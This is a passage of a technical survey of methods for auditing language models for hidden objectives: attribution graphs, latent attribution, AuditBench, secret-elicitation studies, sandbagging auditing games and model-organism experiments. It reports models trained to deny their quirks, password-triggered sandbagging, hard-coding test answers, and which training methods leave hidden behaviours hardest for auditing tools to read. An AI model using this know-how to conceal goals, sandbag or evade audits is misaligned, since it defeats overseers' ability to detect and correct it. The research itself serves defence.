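How much a search that finds nothing should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on how often the method exposes a hidden goal when there is one. Nobody has measured this rate for attribution graphs. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method would expose 25% of hidden goals, with no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still 0.075/0.975, or about 8%. If the method exposed 95% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

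Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways in which a graph can miss the important part of a computation, and some of them apply directly to hidden flaws:

- **Attention.** The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude Haiku 3.5 answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and left out how the model had picked the right year. A backdoor that works by redirecting attention to a trigger word could be just as hard to see.
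- **Unusual inputs.** For a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A trigger made of strange text might produce the same result.
- **Missing behaviour.** By default, the graph contains only active features. The bias against advice to see a doctor, for example, shows up as something the model leaves out. A feature for that advice, if the objective had suppressed it, would not appear unless the researcher thought to add it.

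Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A goal that the transcoder split among dozens of narrow features would be harder to notice than the Oxford study, which a single feature represented.

More troubling, the graph may show a path the model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and common penalties on feature activity can encourage this. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

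When a model has a hidden objective, that objective could be the missing middle step. If the true chain ran from the chat format to reward-model bias to chocolate, a transcoder might represent it as direct links from chat and recipe features to chocolate. This is a reason not to be too confident that the soup answer was mostly habit. The steering results are better evidence because they come from the original model, but Lindsey and colleagues pushed the features below zero, so the results don't show how much the features normally contribute.

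### Comparing a model before and after training

A transcoder for a whole model takes a lot of compute to train, and each attribution graph takes an experienced reader an hour or two to understand. Researchers at OpenAI have worked on the narrower task of finding the few features in a sparse autoencoder that cause a known kind of bad answer.

Their earlier method compares a model before and after fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice in a single field. One version, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers measured how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features had risen on 44 test prompts. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features with the largest increases, and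 kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity sometimes showed that a training procedure was producing misalignment before the researchers' tests of sampled answers did. That would count as discovering a problem early, but only a kind of problem they had already studied.

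The method needs a copy of the model from before the harmful training. It can also discard important features at the first step, because the features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on bad medical advice may make features for medicine more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison designed to cancel out such changes in subject matter. However, it still selects features by hand from the 200 with the largest increases, favouring those whose explanations mention jailbreaks, harmful content or deception. A hidden objective that shows up mainly through chocolate would not stand out by these criteria.

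### Latent attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) try to select causes directly, using only the misbehaving model. They start with a prompt and a bad completion C. The loss L is the negative log of the probability the model gives C, so it rises as C becomes less likely.

Let a be the model's activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d the decoder direction of one feature. The product a·d measures how far the activation extends in the feature's direction. To test whether the feature contributed to C, one could replace a·d with its average value ā·d and measure the change in loss:

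ΔL = L(with ā·d) − L(with a·d)

A positive ΔL means that C became less likely without the feature's usual contribution. But this takes a separate run of the model for each feature, and the autoencoder has about 2 million. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore approximate the change by a straight line:

1. Compute g, the gradient of L with respect to the activation a. A single backward pass gives it for every token.
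2. The slope of the loss in the feature's direction is g·d.
3. The replacement moves the activation in that direction by ā·d − a·d.
4. The change in loss is roughly the slope times the distance, which gives

δ = (g·d)(ā·d − a·d) = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

If g·d = −0.4, a·d = 3 and ā·d = 0.5, then δ = 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, so setting the feature to its average value should raise the loss by about 1. If L is the total loss in natural logarithms, the bad completion would then be about 37% as likely as before.

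A feature gets a nonzero score only if it has both a nonzero slope and an unusual activation. A feature with a slope of −0.4 scores zero if its activation is at its average level. Steering with that feature might well cause the behaviour, but the feature did not cause it here.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over the prompt tokens for a bad completion, subtract the same average for a good completion of that prompt, and average the difference over many pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on it are identical and only the slopes differ. If the bad completion scores 1.0 and the slope for the good completion is −0.36, the good completion scores 0.9 and the difference is only 0.1. Such a feature probably makes almost any answer to that prompt more likely. If the slope is +0.2 instead, the good completion scores −0.5 and the difference is 1.5, because the feature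 makes the bad answer more likely and the good one less likely.

This approximation is closely related to gradient times input and has the same weakness when the output levels off. That can happen when either of two features is enough to produce the bad completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation can give better approximations in such cases.

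The choice of ā matters especially for hidden objectives. In the Haiku variant, one bias feature was active in all 100 chats. If an auditor computed ā from conversations with that model, a·d and ā·d would both be about 3, and δ would be about zero however much the feature affected the answer. An average over text outside the chat format would avoid this, because the feature is rarely active there. Attribution graphs don't have this problem, since an edge is proportional to the feature's full activity. The problem with ā follows from the formula but has not come up in an experiment, because neither of the case studies below involved a concealed objective.

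### Two case studies and a shared feature

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers. They ranked the features by the difference in attribution between the two and examined the top 100. Many were clearly related to misalignment. The tokens closest to the top-ranked features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

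The second case study used 148 pairs and examined a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

In both cases, the researchers also ranked features by how much more active they were in the misbehaving model than in a separate well-behaved one. They then steered with the top 100 features from each list, either suppressing a feature in the misbehaving model or activating it in the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the features chosen by attribution could reduce or produce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

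Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't find this surprising, since attribution, unlike a difference in activity, selects for causal influence. They expect the advantage to be greater after broader training, when more features change for unrelated reasons. The steering test is still useful because it generates new completions, so the attribution scores did not guarantee the result. But it only indirectly checks what caused the original hostile answers, because steering with a feature that played little part in them could still make the model give new ones.

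Unexpectedly, the same feature, which the researchers call "provocative", came first in both case studies. Of all the features tested, it also had the strongest steering effect towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The tokens closest to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The texts on which it is most active are mostly heated political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive and often violent language.

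Before this, there was little reason to group a model that gives malicious advice with one that agrees too readily with its users. The shared feature is therefore a new finding about the cause, but the researchers already knew about both behaviours. They had to pair bad answers with good ones before they could compute any scores. An auditor looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger would have no bad answers to use. The auditor could easily collect pairs of recipes with and without chocolate for the model that puts it in onion soup, but would first have to decide that the chocolate was worth investigating.

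## Which auditing tools find hidden behaviour most often?

Researchers have mostly tried attribution graphs and sparse features on one or two models whose flaws they already knew, so those studies can't show which tool an auditor should try first on an unfamiliar model. A fair comparison needs many models with different hidden behaviours, and an auditor who investigates all of them with one tool at a time.

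*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models. The best were black-box tools that automatically wrote many different prompts. Tools that use the model's internals helped on the easiest models, but on average they slightly lowered success on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

The researchers trained each of the 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play PRISM-4, a fictional company's assistant, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours are effectively backdoors because they need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data.

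The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

They also trained the models not to confess in two ways. In both, one language model tried to extract confessions from the target model, and another rewrote the target's replies to remove anything revealing. With supervised fine-tuning, the target learned to imitate the rewritten replies. With KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, it also learned to avoid the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in their March 2026 announcement of the benchmark that KTO had cut confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1%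 for models trained on conversations.

The researchers later found a mistake in the KTO data. In about 11% of the training pairs, the text to imitate was a user's message instead of the assistant's reply, so the models sometimes ended their answers with an invented user reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The success rates below come from the repeated experiments.

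The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, including over several turns and with its own system prompts. One configuration allows only chat, and the other 12 each add one tool. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether any guess describes the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each configuration gets 896 runs.

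### What ten guesses do to the score

A run counts as a success if any one of the ten guesses is right, so the success rates are higher than they would be if the agent had to give a single answer. Suppose that in 35.5% of runs, the agent's list contains one right guess and nine wrong ones. With only one guess, its success rate would probably lie between about 3.6%, if it picked from the list at random, and 35.5%, if it always picked the right one.

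The benchmark doesn't penalise the agent for wrong guesses. The agent's instructions state that someone has planted a behaviour and encourage it to keep uncertain candidates on its list. A guess must name the specific behaviour, so writing that the model is biased isn't enough. But every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report one in a model that has none.

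The same rule applies to every tool, so it shouldn't distort the ranking much, though it may favour a tool that gives the agent many different leads over one that gives it a single strong lead.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter rule for an auditor of PRISM-4 models. The auditor reads a set of questions and answers from a model that may have a hidden behaviour, then must name the single most likely behaviour or conclude that there is none.

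### Success rates

Researchers had already used three of the black-box tools on the Llama replica: writing the first words of the model's reply for it (prefilling), having it write the user's next message (user sampling), and having it continue plain text without a chat format (text completion).

Each of these tools also has a "scaffolded" version. The agent can supply a hint about what to explore, and a second language model writes 20 or 100 different prompts based on it. The tool runs all the prompts on the target and returns the results together.

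The table gives the share of runs in which the agent made a correct guess.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Without scaffolding, the three tools were no better than chat alone. The gain therefore comes from generating many varied prompts, which the agent could have done itself but usually didn't.

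Much of the gain was also limited to models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models after supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% after KTO. The overall rate was 58.0%, and each combination of planting and concealment training covers 14 models, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool works best when it resembles the training, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour will readily write more of the same when given the opening of one.

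The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and then received KTO training. The tools' average success rate on these models was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and received supervised training against confession. On the hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tool with a poor overall rate can still be useful for particular behaviours. Petri is a separate auditing agent that expands short instructions into long test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on each target in advance and let the investigator read summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. With these summaries, the investigator found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. For a model that withholds information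 to protect animals, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. Petri used its standard instructions, which mostly concern sabotage, so it missed much of what the researchers had planted.

### How much did the white-box tools help?

The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer directly into a next-token prediction, which the model normally does only after its last layer. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.

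For the oracle, the researchers took activations at layer 40 on 50 prompts and asked the same question about each token five times, because the answers vary. This produced short descriptions similar to those from the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. The descriptions are sometimes too general or unreliable to suggest a useful line of investigation.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest kind of model, which was trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning against confession. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best on these models, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The average stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations and then with the same fine-tuning. After KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents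 and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations.

Part of the improvement on the easiest models may come from tuning, because six of those 14 models were also used to develop the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools and choose settings such as steering strength and the threshold for discarding incoherent groups of features. These 12 models covered six behaviours, each planted in both ways, and all had supervised training against confession.

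The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of access to the model's internals. The scaffolded tools let an agent follow up on an idea with up to 100 new prompts at a time. The agent can't direct the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools, which return results for the same 50 prompts every time. An agent that suspects something about AI policy can't use them to check which features are active when the model discusses a particular law. A white-box tool that allowed this might be considerably more useful.

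### The model that opposes AI regulation

One hidden behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when someone discusses specific legislation. An agent that talks about recipes or holidays won't notice it, and even a general conversation about AI may not bring it out. These results are for the version trained on documents and given supervised training against confession.

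| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The 50 prompts for the sparse autoencoder were general questions about hidden motives, such as "What are you not allowed to say?" Even so, the active features included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. The agent therefore questioned the model on AI policy and found that the model selectively opposed AI regulation.

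This counts as discovery because the agent had no biased answer to explain when it read the features. The features suggested the subject, regulation, and ordinary questions then revealed the behaviour. Without those questions, an auditor would have known only that the model was representing regulation, which could also be true of a model that strongly supports it.

Still, this was a favourable case, because the model was one of the 12 used to develop the tools. Sixteen runs on a single model are too few to distinguish a tool that succeeds 14 times from one that succeeds 15 times. In any case, the scaffolded tools found the behaviour without access to the model's internals.

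For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, and chat alone rarely revealed the behaviour. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs when the model had learned from documents and in 14 of 16 when it had learned from conversations. Both versions had supervised training against confession. When asked to write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to be from Anthropic in some conversations and from other AI companies in others, compared the replies and noticed the favouritism.

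The agent had recovered a trigger without seeing it used. User sampling and Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models both rely on models' tendency to reproduce text from their training. User sampling has the advantage of working even when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase, because different invented users can mention Anthropic in different words. This result is stronger evidence than the regulation case because the behaviour was not among the six used for development.

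### Why good evidence did not become a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator agent. They ran it on fixed prompts, then had another language model that knew the planted behaviour judge whether the output would help someone find it. Some tools that produced good evidence in this test didn't improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

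In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Among models trained on documents, agents with plain text completion found some behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although scaffolded text completion found them reliably. Agents also used prefilling poorly. They started the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway, such as "I'm happy to help with that", which are unlikely to get the model to reveal a hidden behaviour.

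In other cases, the tool distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. Agents without the summaries almost never considered these ideas.

Honesty steering caused a similar problem. The researchers steered the model with the difference between its activations on an honest answer and on a dishonest one. The steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The tool also returned the ordinary reply, so the agent still had the information it would have got from chat. The drop from 35.5% to 22.3% therefore seems to come mainly from how the agent used the steered replies.

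Agents sometimes had relevant evidence but still didn't form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, then presents the code as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents interpreted it as flattery.

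A person who knows the answer can easily see why a feature for programming competitions is relevant. The agent had to choose among many features and many possible behaviours, so a test in which the judge knows the answer will make a tool look more useful than it is to an auditor. Better agents may narrow this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available in late 2026.

### The missing attribution tools

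None of the 13 configurations included input attribution, training-data attribution or latent attribution. The agents couldn't score the words of a prompt by their influence on an answer, and they couldn't search or rank the training data, which had been very useful in the 2025 auditing game. The sparse autoencoder tool ranked features by how active they were, without calculating how much they contributed to any answer.

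AuditBench therefore provides no direct evidence on whether attribution finds hidden behaviour more often than these tools do, but its results suggest when attribution could be useful. In the regulation case, the agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in one of 16 runs, probably because it seldom asked a question that produced a biased answer. If so, input attribution would have had no biased answer to explain in most of the other runs. With the model that cheats on programming problems, an agent might obtain a dishonest solution without seeing what was wrong with it. Latent attribution could then help by identifying which few of the many active features led to that solution.

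Training-data attribution might help more on the models trained on conversations, where the other tools did poorly. If an agent traced one odd reply to a handful of the 3,000 demonstration conversations, reading them together could make their common pattern obvious. Nobody has tested this on the benchmark. A good test would also give some agents a plain text search of the same data, because reading a few demonstrations might be enough to reveal the pattern without attribution.

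### When the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods worked best, on a narrower task. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- The second obeys instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and refuses to reveal what they mean.
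- The third has learned the user's gender from its training and adjusts its advice accordingly, but claims not to know it.

The auditor was a small language model that was told in advance which kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling led to correct guesses of the instruction and the gender over 90% of the time. An opening such as "My secret is:" makes the model likely to complete the sentence. These methods mostly failed for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English token. They worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

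Prefilling was far more successful here than the plain version in AuditBench, probably in part because the auditor knew what it was looking for. The researchers had also tried several openings on separate prompts and kept the best one. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, had trained the AuditBench models specifically not to confess after a prefilled opening.

White-box tools usually helped, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave the auditor a clearer advantage on ordinary questions that the model needs the secret to answer. Lists of tokens were generally more useful than descriptions of features, which makes sense when the secret is a single word or one of two genders.

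Their way of ranking features could be useful to other auditors. The score of a feature is

(average activation at the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in general text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has its activation multiplied by 9.2, while one that is active on half of all tokens has it multiplied by only 0.7. This reduces the scores of features for grammar and other common properties. It should also suit the Haiku model's main bias feature, which was rarely active outside chats.

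In an earlier draft of the study, the white-box tools looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained those models only on conversations related to the secret, which biased the activations towards it. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret, and the white-box tools were then largely ineffective when the auditor asked for the word directly.

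### When some of the models are innocent

An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it has any hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A red team trained five models, including some that didn't sandbag, and a blue team had to decide which ones did.

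Two of the models underperformed under specific conditions. Cedar imitated the answers of a much smaller model unless a password appeared before the prompt. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the descriptions of its software tools were indented by the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed normally. The red team also gave some of the models harmless but distracting habits to provoke false alarms.

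The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also train the models. The table shows the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Sandbagging? | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitates a smaller model | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking exercises, uses double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
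| Baobab | Uses double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sometimes switches language while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | None, but looks larger than it is | No | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. The high probabilities of sandbagging are probably somewhat exaggerated, because a sandbagging model counted as detected only if the team gave it a probability of at least 90%.

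The tool-to-agent gap also affected this human team. Its deception probes gave Cedar consistently high scores on many evaluations, which they did for no other model, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. It had some reason for caution, because double negatives also set off the probes, including in the benign Baobab.

Training was the most effective method. In the second phase, the team trained a model on one correct solution to a test and checked how much its score on that test improved. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its judgement of the model. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercises, but in a later experiment, training raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. However, Baobab also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, so improvement alone doesn't prove sandbagging.

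The test did not use attribution. The first phase banned anything that needs gradients, which excludes most attribution methods. After the game, Taylor and colleagues examined the models with sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features, but they couldn't tell whether the blue team could have used these without falsely flagging harmless models. With one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, the study is too small to give reliable detection rates.

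### When a model has only 25 inputs

Behavioural probing works much better when an auditor can try most of the inputs a model might receive. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models that predict outcomes after a stroke. Each model takes 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient is unconscious, and 21 of them are yes-or-no.

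They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. One kind of flaw lowers the predicted risk for patients who meet two or three conditions at once, much like a trigger with several parts. It subtracts 1 from the log-odds, so a patient whose predicted risk should be 50% gets 27%. The other flaws reverse the effect of a known risk factor or make the risk jump at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age.

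GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 models three times by writing code that gave the model invented patients and read its predictions. It found the planted flaw in all three runs for 23 models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%) and in none for the other model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew which three kinds of flaw to program it for. The prompt for GPT-6 Astra also listed these three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

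A chat model has no short list of inputs that an auditor can vary in turn, so this success rate wouldn't carry over directly to hidden objectives. The false alarms may be more relevant. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check automatically, and 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real effects too small to pass, but 15% of all 1,089 reports described something they couldn't find in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

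A developer who rejected every model for which an audit reported a problem would reject nearly all the clean ones. The order of the reports was more informative, at least for flawed models. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so GPT-6 Astra would have done almost as well with one guess. On clean models, the first problem passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. Liu and Yang suggest having a program test each report with further queries before anyone reads it.

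## Do results on deliberately altered models carry over to other models?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on thousands of examples about one subject. A commercial model that developed a hidden objective by accident would more likely have learned it during ordinary training, from examples scattered among millions about other subjects. If narrow fine-tuning leaves marks that ordinary training doesn't, an auditing tool could find planted flaws by detecting those marks but miss flaws that arose by accident.

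### Traces in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such marks in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six were the secret-word models of Cywiński and colleagues, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

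The method needs the model from before the fine-tuning, but no knowledge of the flaw:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words. One way is the logit lens. Another is Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a token.
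4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the average difference while it answers 20 everyday prompts.

Averaging isolates the part of the fine-tuning's effect that is the same on every text. If the rest varied independently from one text to the next, averaging over 10,000 texts would shrink it by a factor of about 100 and leave the constant part unchanged. Input attribution instead misses the constant part, because it gives no credit to a contribution that is the same for every prompt.

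The constant part was easy to interpret. Depending on the kind of flaw and the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, although the web texts were not. For one cake model, the top token was "Culinary". When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

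Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the model had been fine-tuned on. Another model, which knew the answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. Each "question" in the table is one prompt that the agent sends to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
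|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the models with false facts, a grade of 2 means only that the agent named the subject, such as cake baking, though this still tells the auditor what to ask about. The black-box agents lacked the tools that did best in AuditBench, which write many varied prompts automatically, so the gap between 91% and 39% probably overstates the advantage of looking inside the model.

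Even so, this is full discovery, because the agent starts with neither a bad output nor a suspected subject. A company that keeps copies of its models from each stage of training could use this method, as could someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of an open model and can also download the original.

The traces seem to be specific to narrow fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat training in the same way, they found few traces or none. Training on a somewhat broader subject area left weaker traces than narrow fine-tuning did. In another test, they compared the fine-tuned chat models with base models from before any chat training, so the difference also included everything the models had learned about being an assistant. The agent still identified the planted facts about as well as before, so fine-tuning on documents about a single subject had left a stronger mark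 than all of chat training.

### Overfitting and dilution

The likely cause is overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so the model can lower its training loss by favouring cake-related text in every context, and there is no other text in the dataset on which this bias would raise the loss.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested then became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the bias were a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing the part along arbitrary directions worsened its predictions by about as much.

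If the traces come from a lack of variety in the training text, adding other text should weaken them. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

The added text sometimes weakened the planted belief too. Adding the first 4,000 texts removed the readable traces from Llama 3.2 1B, but the model also adopted the false facts less firmly. This weakening was much smaller in the other two models. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from hiding the belief better and how much from planting it less firmly.

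### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by comparing models that show the same behaviour equally often. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks are a set of false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

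They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six fine-tuned the finished model on example conversations, on synthetic documents or with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, "integrated" method, they worked the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training and repeated that stage, to approximate a model that had picked up the quirk during its original training. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data so that nearly all the other versions showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's.

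They made another 96 models by distillation. Each began as a clean model and learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model from the other family that already had it. For example, an OLMo model would learn from a Gemma model.

The team then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how a model's representations change between layers. The table shows how often, on average, the activation oracles correctly identified a quirk from the model's activations on prompts unrelated to it.

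| Models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated method | 10.8% |
| Distilled, all | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models with DPO after training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from models with the integrated method | 4.8% |

A distilled model would show the quirk about as often as the model it learned from, but the oracle would identify the quirk far less often in the distilled model. This may be because fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves a signature in the activations. A distilled model learns only from another model's normal answers, so it may acquire the quirk without the signature.

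The integrated method produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering with almost every quirk in both model families. Otherwise, the results followed little pattern. A training method that made the submarine quirk easy to read could make the Italian one hard to read, and some rankings changed between OLMo and Gemma. Regenerating the submarine data with a language model, instead of using existing text, generally made that quirk harder to read at the same strength. Chance in training doesn't seem to explain the differences, because shuffling the order of the data changed the scores very little. But the team had the resources to run this check only for the cake quirk, which was already hard to read.

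Dilution did not reliably make the quirk harder to read here. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, adding unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to read in two cases, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, so part of dilution's effect in the earlier study may have come from weakening the planted belief. This can't fully explain the effect, because the belief weakened little in two of that study's three models. Steering with activation differences, the technique most like the earlier study's, gave too few usable results to settle the question.

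Most of these scores also depend on having the original model for comparison, and the oracles and the logit lens did worse without it. Sparse autoencoders gave so little signal that the team left them out of the main results. The models are tiny by current standards and the quirks are trivial, so 16.3% does not predict the success rate on a large model with a dangerous objective. But the result makes a single success rate for an auditing tool hard to interpret. It also complicates AuditBench's finding that white-box tools helped mainly on models trained on documents, because AuditBench did not match its models on how strongly they showed each behaviour.

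### When training damages the model

Narrow training can also make a flaw harder to detect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues compared two of the cake models, both of which gave the false facts 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens turned up cake-related words more often in the model that answered normally. Across 19 of the small OLMo models, success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. An auditor who tried the logit lens only on models damaged by narrow training would probably underrate it.

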